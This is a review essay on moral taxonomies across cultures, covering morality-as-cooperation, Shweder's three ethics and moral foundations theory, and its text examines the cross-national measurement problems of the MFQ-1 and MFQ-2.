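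Moral foundations theory, in turn, covers only some of the seven morals. *Less Is Moral* (2026) matches group loyalty and deference to two of the foundations but finds no counterpart for kinship, heroism or property. Both the seven morals and the moral foundations may miss concerns that matter mainly outside the West. For that reason, *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from traditional lists of acts said to bring divine punishment and looks for moral categories in them.

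These gaps matter to anyone who labels text with the seven morals, as *MoVa* (2025) does alongside Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. For example, a passage condemning someone for desecrating a grave doesn't clearly fit any of the seven.

### Could anything count against the theory?

Bloom asked what would prove the theory wrong. Some utilitarians think family ties carry no special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference altogether. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for such cases and found none among the 60 societies, so these views are probably outliers. That is a fair answer about societies, since the theory doesn't imply that every individual would agree.

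The harder objections concern morals that seem unrelated to cooperation. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the Indian rule against killing cows, which by their account has caused overgrazing and hunger, and to bans on selling kidneys, which prevent deals that would benefit both sides. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares. Smith and Kurzban conclude that people use morals to serve themselves as well as to cooperate.

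Curry and his co-authors accept most of these facts but say they follow from the theory. A strategy that evolved for cooperation should favour the person who uses it, work as a simple rule rather than a careful calculation, and sometimes misfire, especially in new situations such as organ transplants. People may protect cows as members of the family, as symbols of the group, out of gratitude, or to display wealth.

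They treat sexual morality in the same way. Bloom had called a cooperative explanation of it a "nonstarter", and the reply offers one for each of the seven kinds of cooperation. On this account, infidelity breaks an exchange, eloping defies the elders, and monogamy shares out partners fairly. Some of these explanations lead to testable predictions. But the authors devised them already knowing which behaviour people condemn, and with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, it is hard to think of a rule that could not be explained this way.

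The philosopher David Wong made a related point, that people also admire lives that are beautiful, independent or graceful, as in the Confucian appreciation of ritual. He suspects that the term "cooperation" is too vague to make clear what it covers. Curry and his co-authors replied that humans have many goals, and that only the cooperative ones are moral. That definition protects the theory from counterexamples, because no survey could then find a moral value that isn't cooperative.

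The narrower prediction, that no society condemns the seven behaviours in themselves, doesn't have this problem. A society that disapproved of helping relatives or repaying debts in general would refute it. However, the theory allows for disapproval when a behaviour interferes with a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Researchers would need to say beforehand which morals should give way, and where, so that this exception couldn't be used to explain away every counterexample.

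If morals solve problems of cooperation, as the theory holds, people should care most about the ones that solve the problems they face most often. In the hawk-dove game, for example, respect for possession should weaken where the harm from fighting is small compared with the value of the prize. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the morals differently, that some put family above the group and others put it below, and that revenge sometimes gave way to keeping the peace. Neither ethnographic study tested the prediction. The first recorded only whether a moral was present, and the second compared regions and ways of making a living without measuring the cooperative problems people there faced.

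## Do autonomy, community and divinity cover moral thinking everywhere?

Rules about purity and the sacred are hard to fit into Curry and colleagues' theory of morality-as-cooperation, but Shweder gives them their own category. Curry and colleagues list kinds of conduct that people approve of, while Shweder sorts the reasons people give for calling an act right or wrong. He argues that these reasons fall into three groups, which he calls ethics, each starting from a different idea of what a person is.

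Suppose a man with a terminal illness asks a doctor to help him die. People could argue about his request in all three ways.

| Ethic | What a person is | What makes an act wrong | A reason to help him | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | An individual with preferences | It hurts someone or violates their rights | He should not have to bear the pain | He may be too frightened to choose freely |
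| Community | A member of a group, with a role in it | It fails a duty or undermines the group | A family should respect its eldest member's wishes | He still has duties to his children |
| Divinity | A being with something sacred within | It pollutes or degrades what is sacred | No one should hold back a soul that is ready to leave | Only God may take the life that God gave |

An ethic is therefore a way of arguing, and people who share one can still disagree about what to do.

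### From Bhubaneswar to the three ethics

Shweder's work began as a challenge to two theories of how children learn morality. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people first obey out of fear of punishment, then follow the norms of their group, and that some then work out principles of justice for themselves. In his theory, moral understanding grows out of convention. Elliot Turiel, another psychologist, thought that even young children can tell morality from convention. They judge hitting wrong everywhere because it hurts, but they think coming to school without a uniform is wrong only where the school requires one. Both theories limited morality to harm, rights and justice.

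Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller tested these theories in *Culture and moral development*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987). They interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. The families in Bhubaneswar were Brahman or "Untouchable". The 39 cases they asked about included harm and injustice, but also food, clothing and the roles of men and women. In one, a widow eats fish. In another, an eldest son has his hair cut the day after his father's death.

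All the Indian groups treated such rules as obligations that bind everyone, while the Americans judged some of them to be conventions. Shweder and his co-authors concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of convention. That conclusion, if correct, contradicts Kohlberg's view that moral understanding grows out of a stage based on convention and Turiel's view that children everywhere discover convention as a category.

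Shweder set out the three ethics in 1990. In a 1997 chapter on the "Big Three" of morality, he and his colleagues analysed how Hindu Indians explained their judgements of actions. *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) describes the method as a hierarchical cluster analysis of the themes in these explanations. Such an analysis usually starts with each theme on its own and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until all the themes form a single tree. Themes such as harm and rights fell on one large branch, duty and hierarchy on another, and sanctity and pollution on a third.

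Cluster analysis produces a tree from almost any data, and researchers decide how many branches to count as groups. The three groups here came from explanations given by Indians, so the finding is partly about them. Westerners can easily understand the three ethics, but Rozin and colleagues noted that researchers still had to find out whether moral issues cluster this way in all cultures.

### Whom does the widow harm?

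Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig objected that the widow's meal means different things in Bhubaneswar and the United States. As Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) retell the argument in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, people in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans, who don't believe this, see only an arbitrary rule about food. Both groups may agree that it is wrong to harm one's spouse and disagree only about whether the widow's meal does so. Turiel and his colleagues also suspected that the interview questions had affected the results, because Shweder's team found few conventional judgements even among Americans, while other researchers regularly found many.

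Haidt and colleagues designed a study to meet both objections. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. Each city's sample had 30 adults and 30 children of high social class, and the same numbers of low social class. The adults of high social class were university students.

The stories described private acts that had no obvious victim but were likely to offend. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a story told only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

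The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the respondent, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. To find out whether respondents thought the act was wrong everywhere, the interviewers described two countries, one where people often did it and one where they never did. A respondent who said that one country had a bad custom was treating the rule as universal. The table gives the average percentage of the five stories for each group of adults. The last column includes only the cases that the respondent called both harmless and bothersome.

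| Adults | Saw possible harm | Judged wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, though harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 14% | 10% |

Differences in perceived harm explain little of this pattern. The two Philadelphia groups saw harm about equally often, yet the low-status group was more than four times as likely to judge that an act was wrong everywhere. The Philadelphians' answers also address Turiel's second objection, because they clearly distinguished pushing a child off a swing from breaking a rule about school uniforms. Low-status children in Recife barely made that distinction.

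Class mattered more than city, which Haidt and colleagues had not expected. Among adults, city did not significantly affect whether they wanted someone stopped or punished for an act. It significantly affected whether they judged an act wrong everywhere, but only once the researchers removed the harmful and inoffensive cases. In Philadelphia, all the students were White and all the low-status adults were Black, so class coincided with race. But everyone in the Porto Alegre sample was White, and the gap between classes was still wide. Students in the United States and Brazil gave similar answers, so interviewing only students would have made moral thinking look far more uniform than it was.

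The study also suggests that people sometimes find harm after they have condemned an act. One child who disapproved of using the flag as a rag explained hesitantly that it might clog the drain. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether people were bothered by an act matched whether they judged it universally wrong in 70% of cases, while whether they saw harm in it matched in only 56%. In the permissive groups, seeing harm matched that judgement more often than being bothered did, in 66% of cases compared with 55%.

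This is a good reply to the claim that morality everywhere is about harm, though it doesn't settle the case of the widow. Haidt and colleagues showed that many Brazilians and Americans condemn acts they consider harmless, but Turiel could still be right that people in Bhubaneswar condemned the widow's meal because they believed it harmed her husband. Some of Haidt's respondents may also have said that nobody was hurt while having a vaguer harm in mind, such as damage to the country's sense of identity.

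### Three emotions for three ethics

Rozin and colleagues proposed that violations of community provoke contempt, violations of autonomy anger, and violations of divinity disgust. If they are right, and people everywhere have all three emotions, that is a reason to expect all three ethics everywhere. The researchers gave students in the United States and Japan short descriptions of situations and had them choose the facial expression or word that fitted an onlooker's reaction. Of the 27 situations they analysed, they had designed 12 to violate community, 10 autonomy and 5 divinity.

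| Ethic violated | Predicted emotion | Faces, US | Faces, Japan | Words, US | Words, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Contempt | 66% | 53% | 28% | 26% |
| Autonomy | Anger | 57% | 53% | 58% | 46% |
| Divinity | Disgust | 71% | 53% | 79% | 46% |

In every column of the table, people chose the predicted emotion more often than either of the other two. The evidence was weakest for contempt, since nearly half the answers to the community violations were that none of the three words fitted. The community violations were also milder than the others, so contempt might be a response to minor offences in general. Rozin and colleagues therefore compared four of the worse community violations with four milder autonomy violations. The students still chose the contempt face more often than the anger face for the community violations (56% to 34%), and the anger face more often for the autonomy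 violations (53% to 39%).

The disgust result is less informative. The divinity situations included eating rotten meat and biting into an apple with a worm in it, and these received some of the highest disgust scores. Almost any theory of disgust would predict that, and neither act is obviously a moral violation.

In a second study, Rozin and colleagues described the three ethics to other students, 36 American and 100 Japanese, and asked which one each situation violated. On average, only 43% of the Americans and 40% of the Japanese chose the most popular answer for a situation. The researchers had intended queue-jumping as a violation of autonomy, but both groups most often placed it under community. Americans placed the divinity violations under divinity only 22% of the time, and more than half the time they said that no ethic applied. Rozin and colleagues called these results sobering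 and blamed the ambiguity of real situations, since people disagree about whether rights extend to ancestors, souls or the body after death.

That ambiguity also complicates the dispute with Turiel. If the widow wrongs her husband's spirit, her act could count as a harm, a failure of wifely duty or an offence against the sacred. Haidt and colleagues chose to count every mention of harm as autonomy, even when the victim was a dead mother's spirit.

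### Age, religion and a questionnaire

Much of the later evidence comes from the psychologist Lene Jensen, who codes people's explanations of their moral judgements by ethic. Her *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism* reports interviews with 80 adults aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States. In both countries, religious progressives gave more autonomy reasons and orthodox believers gave more divinity reasons. Asked about suicide in terminal illness, orthodox believers in both often said that such decisions belonged to God, while many progressives said that nobody should have to bear the pain. Like the comparison of social classes in Brazil and Philadelphia, this suggests that moral reasoning differs within countries.

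Jensen also expects the ethics to develop at different ages, with autonomy appearing early and community growing as a child's social world widens. Divinity should emerge in adolescence where people think of God as abstract and distant, but earlier where children see adults bathe, dress and feed the gods every day, as in some Hindu communities.

Jensen and McKenzie (2016), in *The moral reasoning of U.S. evangelical and mainline Protestant children*, compared the moral reasons given by 120 evangelical and mainline children, adolescents and adults. Children used more autonomy reasons and fewer community reasons than the older groups, and the differences between the two religious groups became pronounced with age. Evangelical adolescents and adults often used divinity reasons, more for public issues than private ones, while mainline adults used them for private issues. So a person may hold an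 ethic and still think it doesn't belong in public debate. The study included no Hindu children, so it could not test the prediction that they use divinity reasons earlier.

In *The Community, Autonomy, and Divinity Scale (CADS)*, Guerra and Giner-Sorolla (2010) developed a questionnaire to make comparisons easier, because interviews take a long time to code. They wrote 107 possible reasons for calling something right or wrong, such as "It respects family traditions", and kept the 82 that at least 70% of 15 judges assigned to the same ethic. After testing these on 275 British students, they kept 59 and gave them to students in Britain and northeastern Brazil.

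Three factors described the first British sample well, but they fitted the data from the two-country comparison poorly, even after Guerra and Giner-Sorolla dropped another 16 items. The fit index was 0.81 out of 1, and it rose to 0.90 when they split each ethic in two. They divided community into family and social rules, autonomy into promoting rights and not violating them, and divinity into religious rules and the laws of nature.

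Personal religiosity was strongly related to only one of the two halves of divinity. In Britain, it correlated at 0.65 with concern for religious rules but only 0.06 with concern for the laws of nature, and in Brazil the figures were 0.73 and 0.06. The two concerns did correlate with each other, at 0.47 in Britain and 0.31 in Brazil, so grouping them is reasonable. But a single divinity score would hide the difference between a devout person and a secular one who objects to whatever seems unnatural.

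The autonomy items passed the test of scalar invariance, but four of the fifteen community items and one of the eighteen divinity items did not. The divinity item that failed was "It pollutes the spirit", which sounds the most like the Hindu ideas the ethic came from. Guerra and Giner-Sorolla warn that the scale may not suit other populations, because both countries have a Christian heritage and all the respondents were students. The scale also can't show whether a fourth ethic exists, because the researchers discarded any reason that the judges did not agree to place under one of the three ethics.

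### What would refute the claim?

Shweder claims that all three ethics are available to people everywhere, but that each culture develops some more than others. He calls this position "universalism without uniformity". In the terms used for value taxonomies, it is a claim about prevalence that allows priorities to vary.

The weakest form of the claim, that all three ethics are available everywhere, is very hard to refute. When Haidt and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their judgements, the Philadelphia students used autonomy in 59% of cases, community in 11% and divinity in 9%. They took this to mean that the students' moral talk was largely limited to one ethic. A defender of the three ethics could reply that 9% is enough to show that divinity is available, and that even a society where nobody mentioned it might have left it undeveloped. The claim becomes testable only if researchers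 say in advance how often an ethic must appear, and in response to which questions.

Predictions about which cultures develop which ethic are easier to prove wrong, and one has failed. Rozin and colleagues expected Japanese students to use the community ethic more than American students, because Japanese culture puts more weight on hierarchy and the group. The Japanese students assigned 30.0% of their answers to community and the Americans 33.7%, but the difference was not significant. The test was weak because the samples were students and the situations were fixed. The researchers did not treat the result as evidence against the theory.

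Haidt and colleagues collected 1,620 explanations, and more than a third fitted none of the three ethics. Some restated a rule, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog", and most of the rest had no clear moral content. Others could have belonged to several ethics. When people condemned the son for breaking his promise to his mother, they usually said only that he had broken it, which could be a point about contracts, family duty or a rule learned in childhood. These unclassified explanations show that the three ethics cover less of what people say than the theory suggests, but they are not evidence of a fourth ethic.

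Divinity has the least support outside India. Low-status Brazilian adults condemned most of the offensive acts, but they used divinity in only 7% of their explanations in Recife and 14% in Porto Alegre. It was the most common kind of reason only for the story about the chicken. This may reflect the choice of stories, none of which involved prayer, blasphemy or holy places. There is good evidence that many people moralise more than harm and rights, an idea that Haidt later developed into moral foundations theory. There is weaker evidence that everything else divides into exactly two further ethics, community and divinity.

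A better test would repeat what Shweder did in India. Researchers would record how people in many societies, including small-scale ones, explain their own judgements, then group the themes without fixing the number of groups beforehand. They would also have to let coders assign an explanation to several ethics, since making them choose one would hide any overlap. Jacob Hickman and Allison DiBianca Fasoli have studied such combinations in Hmong and American evangelical families, in a chapter of Jensen's edited volume *Moral Development in a Global World*. If community and divinity reasons nearly always came together in some society, it would be hard to argue that people there had two ethics rather than one.

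## Do the moral foundations hold across countries?

Haidt agreed with Shweder that morality covers more than harm and rights. But Shweder classifies the reasons people give, while Haidt thinks most moral judgements start as quick intuitions and the reasons come later, as with the child who disapproved of cleaning with a flag and then suggested that it might clog the drain. In 2004 Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five such intuitions as the foundations of morality. Care and fairness roughly match Shweder's autonomy; loyalty and authority match community; and purity matches divinity. On this theory, everyone is born with a rough draft of all five, which upbringing and culture then revise.

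Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

### What counts as a foundation

In 2013 the theory's founders set five criteria for calling a moral concern a foundation. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, used those criteria to argue that fairness is two foundations. Equality is the intuition that people should get the same, and proportionality is the intuition that they should get what they have earned.

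| Criterion | Question | Evidence offered for equality and proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of others | Do people apply it to conduct that doesn't affect them? | People use one rule or the other to divide things fairly among groups |
| Quick feeling | Do violations provoke an automatic reaction? | People react quickly and emotionally to breaches of either |
| Spread | Is it common across cultures? | Surveys, experiments and ethnographies report both in many places |
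| Innate preparedness | Does it need little learning? | Both appear in young children and, to some extent, in other primates |
| Evolution | Is there already a good account of how it evolved? | Both can be stable strategies for cooperation |

The third criterion requires only that a foundation be widespread, so a concern can qualify even if one society lacks it. None of the criteria has a threshold, which makes it hard to say which concerns fail to meet them. Other researchers have proposed liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as further foundations. The founders never treated five as the final number, and wrote in 2011 that one of the five might turn out to be two.

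### The first questionnaire

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-1, has 30 items, six for each foundation. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Most of the respondents used to develop it came from a website where people fill in questionnaires about their own morals. About 80% were American, and all answered in English.

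Five factors described those answers better than two or one, and later studies in several countries found the same. But according to Atari and colleagues, the five-factor model fell well short of the usual standards of fit in all these studies. Reliability was also often low outside the West, especially for care and fairness. When researchers compared Iranians with Americans, the questionnaire failed tests of configural, metric and scalar invariance. Translators also had trouble with some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural.

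### Two tests, two headlines

Two large tests of the 20-item short form seem to contradict each other. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, cites one of them as evidence that the five-factor model does not hold across countries. That test used answers from 8,055 people at universities in 27 countries, which the researchers divided into three sets of nine. In every country of the first set, including the United States and Germany, the model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of foundations. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and an estimate that does usually means the model has more factors than the data can support.

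The researchers then pooled the answers from the nine countries and used them to look for a better grouping of the items. Only 10 of the 20 items were most strongly associated with the foundation they were written for. The regrouped model ran in six of the nine countries in the second set but in only two of the last nine. Across the six countries, the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.870. It fell to 0.819 when the researchers required equal loadings across countries and to 0.621 when they also required equal intercepts.

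The other test, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019), used data from 30 societies, grouped as WEIRD and non-WEIRD. It found the same five factors in both groups (configural invariance), but the items' loadings differed, so metric invariance failed. "Stable" in the title refers only to the five-factor structure. Neither test showed that foundation scores can be compared between countries.

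The two tests also grouped people differently. The first fitted the model to each country separately, with 139 to 411 respondents in each. The second compared two large groups, which provide far more answers and so can separate five closely related factors more easily. But this comparison can't show whether the model fits any single country, and Atari and colleagues object to dividing the world in two for this purpose.

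The short form itself may also have caused the failures. In the 27-country test, everyone saw the items in the same order, which may have made neighbouring items correlate more than they should. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (2023) reports that, among 1,496 Dutch students, five factors were too many for the short MFQ-1 but fit the same students' answers to another questionnaire based on the theory. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the MFQ-1 than against the theory. Differences between Western and non-Western morality can't fully explain them, since the model also failed in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands.

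### Building the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire instead of revising the old one. They dropped the relevance format, which had lowered reliability, and wrote 116 statements that people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Because the theory is about intuitions, many statements describe feelings. They cut the list to 90 after a survey in the United States and India, to 71 after adding Iran, and to 50 after surveying the United States, Ecuador and China.

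The second study tested those 50 items on 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each, and produced the final 36. The third compared the new questionnaire with the old among 1,410 people, mostly in the United States. Together the three studies covered 25 populations, a much wider base than the MFQ-1 had. The base was still limited, since all the respondents could complete a survey online and none came from small-scale societies. Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans answered in English.

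The six sets of items were reliable in every nation. Atari and colleagues measured this with omega, which is similar to Cronbach's alpha but doesn't assume that all items reflect a foundation equally well. Omega ranged from 0.73 for purity in Japan to 0.95 for equality in Switzerland.

The items cover equality too narrowly. Atari and colleagues define it as equal treatment as well as equal outcomes, but all six items concern money, resources or rewards, such as the claim that equal incomes would improve the world. Someone who insists on equal rights but accepts unequal incomes would therefore get a low score.

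Purity is even narrower. The items on chastity and virginity until marriage loaded on the purity factor at 0.84 and 0.79, and one about unusual sexual tastes loaded at 0.48. The other three, on treating the body as a temple, natural medicines and foul language, all loaded below 0.30. The purity score therefore largely measures sexual restraint. None of the items is about food or mourning, the subjects of Shweder's cases of the widow who eats fish and the son who cuts his hair.

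### Are equality and proportionality separate?

The correlation between equality and proportionality scores averaged 0.21 across the 19 nations, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People who want equal incomes are, on average, only slightly more likely to want hard work rewarded, so a single fairness score would mix two different concerns. The old fairness score mixed them, correlating at 0.33 with the new equality score and 0.20 with the new proportionality score.

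After the split, people on the left scored higher on equality and people on the right on proportionality, so the earlier finding that liberals care more about fairness depended partly on which kind of fairness the items described. One MFQ-1 item, for example, asked whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit none.

Atari and colleagues suggest that equality and proportionality are more distinct in WEIRD societies. The correlation supporting this was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

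### Which level of invariance held?

The configural result depends on how strict the model is. When Atari and colleagues pooled all 19 nations and allowed each item to load on every foundation, the CFI was 0.979. When they required each item to belong to one foundation and fitted the model to the nations side by side, it was 0.896. They call this strong evidence of configural invariance, but 0.896 is below both the 27-country test's target of 0.95 and the looser conventional cutoff of 0.90. Two other fit measures were within the usual limits.

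For loadings and intercepts, they used a method called alignment, which first lets each nation have its own values for both. It then searches for the national averages that leave a few large differences in loadings and intercepts between nations and many negligible ones. In the example of Arvia and Belland, the two matching items would set the averages and the mistranslated item would stand out. A rule of thumb is that averages can be compared if no more than 25% of the parameters differ. With six items in 19 nations, each foundation has 114 intercepts.

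| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed | Share of intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0 | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 0 | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 0 | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 0 | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 0 | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 3 | 45 | 39.5% |

Metric invariance held almost perfectly, a great improvement on the MFQ-1. Scalar invariance held only approximately, for five of the six foundations, and loyalty would have failed if one more intercept had differed. Purity clearly failed, and the item about the body as a temple contributed most to the failure.

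### Do countries differ in their morals or in how they answer?

Purity is also the foundation that varied most with culture. Atari and colleagues used an index of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. Scores on all six foundations rose with this distance, with correlations of 0.43 for purity, 0.25 for loyalty and between 0.15 and 0.18 for the others. The result for equality was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest cultural difference is therefore in the one foundation whose averages can't be safely compared, and Atari and colleagues advise caution about this difference. The purity gap between Egypt, at 4.19, and Ireland, at 2.51, is probably too large for differing intercepts alone to explain, but rankings of nations with similar scores mean little.

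Higher scores on every foundation may also reflect agreement bias, since agreeing with any item raises the score. The alignment test can't detect this bias. Atari and colleagues did not centre the scores. The table shows centred scores for four nations, calculated by subtracting each nation's average across the six foundations.

| Nation | Average of the six | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
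|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | +0.20 | −0.62 | +0.19 | +0.24 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | +0.41 | −1.01 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | +0.62 | −0.61 | +0.39 | 0.00 | +0.26 | −0.64 |
| Japan | 2.73 | +0.30 | −0.46 | +0.41 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Japan and New Zealand have almost equal raw scores for purity (2.63 and 2.58), far below Egypt's. On the centred scores, Japan is close to Egypt, and New Zealand differs from both. But centring could also mislead, since Egyptians may hold all six concerns more strongly than the Japanese do. We can't tell from the questionnaire which reading is right.

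The third study gives another reason to suspect agreement bias. People with high equality scores also tended to agree that rewards should follow merit. The correlation was 0.42, almost as high as the 0.50 for proportionality scores. It would be strange for egalitarians to favor merit so strongly, but people who tend to agree with statements regardless of content would agree with both ideas.

Centring doesn't affect the rankings within a nation. Purity ranked lowest in eight of the 19 nations, including France, Ireland and Mexico, and equality ranked lowest in the other eleven, including Egypt, Japan and Kenya. Equality's low rank may be due in large part to items in favour of equal incomes.

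Religion is hard to separate from nationality in these data. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45, but more than four-fifths of the Muslim participants lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

### A different network in each country

To study how the foundations relate to each other, Atari and colleagues drew a network for each nation. Each point is a foundation, and each line shows how strongly people's scores on two foundations are related after controlling for the other four. An algorithm then looks for clusters of closely linked foundations.

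An analysis of MFQ-1 answers from 262,629 visitors to the morals website, treated as American data, found that care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations another, with almost no links between them. But in 16 of the 19 nations surveyed with the MFQ-2, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Care and equality separated from the rest in Ireland and New Zealand, much as in the United States, while equality and purity separated from the rest in Peru. The division into individualizing and binding foundations, which much research on politics relies on, therefore seems to describe a few mostly English-speaking populations.

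The most connected foundation also varied. It was authority in 14 nations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. With only about 205 people per nation, some of these differences may be chance. Agreement bias could also push foundations into one cluster. Even so, the evidence for a shared structure is weaker for the moral foundations than for Schwartz's values, where opposing values stayed opposed in every sample.

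### Tests in single countries

Atari and colleagues tested the six factors on the same answers they had used to choose the final 36 items, so new samples offer a fairer test. In Italy, *Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2* (Frisari, Bonora and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the six factors among 947 adults. It reports only configural invariance across genders, which is not enough to compare the average scores of men and women. In Spain, *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) found adequate reliability in four studies, the first with 956 people. In Poland, *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) describes the fit of the six factors as acceptable.

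Tests outside Europe have been less straightforward. In a Turkish sample of 1,099 people, a six-factor model fitted very well when items could load on several foundations, but noticeably less well when each could load on only one. Five items loaded more strongly on a foundation they were not written for. The six foundations also correlated so highly that the final model placed a single overall factor above them. When participants played games for real money, the questionnaire based on morality-as-cooperation predicted their generosity and cooperation better than the MFQ-2 did, though neither predicted them strongly.

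*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. The six-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.980. But a single-factor model also passed the usual 0.95 threshold, at 0.956, so the good CFI was weak evidence that the foundations are distinct. Reliability was below 0.70 for equality, proportionality and purity, and lowest for purity, at 0.58.

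Wild and colleagues then added the individualizing and binding groups as two broader factors, and these correlated at 0.97. Every foundation loaded above 0.90 on its group except equality, which loaded at 0.41. This implies that care and authority, which belong to different groups, correlated at about 0.79 or more (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90). In this sample, the answers look more like one general moral seriousness plus a view about money than like six separate concerns. Wild and colleagues suggest cultural differences, the wording of the items and the use of English as possible reasons.

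Other evidence suggests that six foundations are too few. Zakharin and Bates, cited by Wild and colleagues, analysed British and American answers and divided loyalty into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to test this seven-factor version with about 1,200 people. They have published their thresholds for fit before collecting any data, counting a CFI above 0.95 as good and one above 0.90 as acceptable. This prevents them from choosing the standard after seeing the result, which was a weakness of the earlier dispute. They have also committed to reporting the result for all 36 items, however poor the fit.

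### A list that can change again

Wider sampling exposed the faults of the MFQ-1 and made a new questionnaire necessary. Fairness was split into equality and proportionality for other reasons, because critics had already argued on theoretical grounds that the theory neglected equality, and studies had separated the two concepts. Data from the 19 nations then showed that the distinction holds in many places. Atari and colleagues present the split as a normal step for a theory that has always left room for more foundations.

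That openness makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can add any new concern they find and count a foundation as two if it divides. It would be a greater problem for the theory if foundations merged, as they nearly did in Ghana.

Atari and colleagues began with definitions of six foundations and wrote questionnaire items to match them, so they had no items to measure a moral concern outside the six. Honour became a candidate foundation after researchers in Iran built a model of moral values from the bottom up. More work of that kind could add more foundations, or show that some populations divide morality differently.

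## Do separately built taxonomies arrive at the same categories?

A taxonomy's own questionnaire can't show that its list is complete, but comparing separately built taxonomies is a partial check. Schwartz started from the requirements of social life, Shweder from interviews in an Indian temple town, and Curry from the mathematics of games. If human values fall into one set of categories, the three lists should be similar.

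The table matches the categories of the four main taxonomies by their definitions. Some of the matches are loose.

| Concern | Schwartz's values | Morality-as-cooperation | Three ethics | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for others | Benevolence, universalism–concern | Family, group | Autonomy, community | Care |
| Loyalty to one's group | Benevolence–dependability, societal security | Group | Community | Loyalty |
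| Obedience and respect | Conformity, tradition, humility | Deference | Community | Authority |
| Equal shares | Universalism–concern | Fairness | Autonomy | Equality |
| Due return for favours or work | None | Reciprocity | Autonomy | Proportionality |
| Helping relatives | Benevolence–caring | Family | Community | None |
| Purity and the sacred | Tradition, in part | None | Divinity | Purity |
| Respect for property | None | Property | Autonomy | None |
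| Bravery | None | Bravery | None | None |
| Making one's own choices | Self-direction | None | Autonomy | None |
| Pleasure and excitement | Hedonism, stimulation | None | None | None |
| Success and power | Achievement, power | None | None | None |

All four lists have a place for care, loyalty, authority and equal shares, but they divide these concerns differently. Shweder puts loyalty and obedience together under community, while Haidt separates them. Schwartz splits loyalty across two values. Haidt's care foundation covers any victim, whereas morality-as-cooperation divides care by relationship. Shweder's ethics are so broad that they match almost every row, which makes their agreement with the other lists less impressive.

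Only Schwartz's list includes non-moral values, so the blanks in the last two rows aren't disagreements. The blanks for purity, property and bravery matter more, because all three moral taxonomies are meant to describe morality in general.

### Do the scores overlap?

Matching definitions is a matter of judgement, so researchers have also compared the same people's scores on two taxonomies. Across five large cross-cultural samples totalling 32,492 people, the two sets of scores were related but not interchangeable. People who favoured self-transcendence over self-enhancement tended to score higher on the individualizing foundations, and those who favoured conservation over openness tended to score higher on the binding ones.

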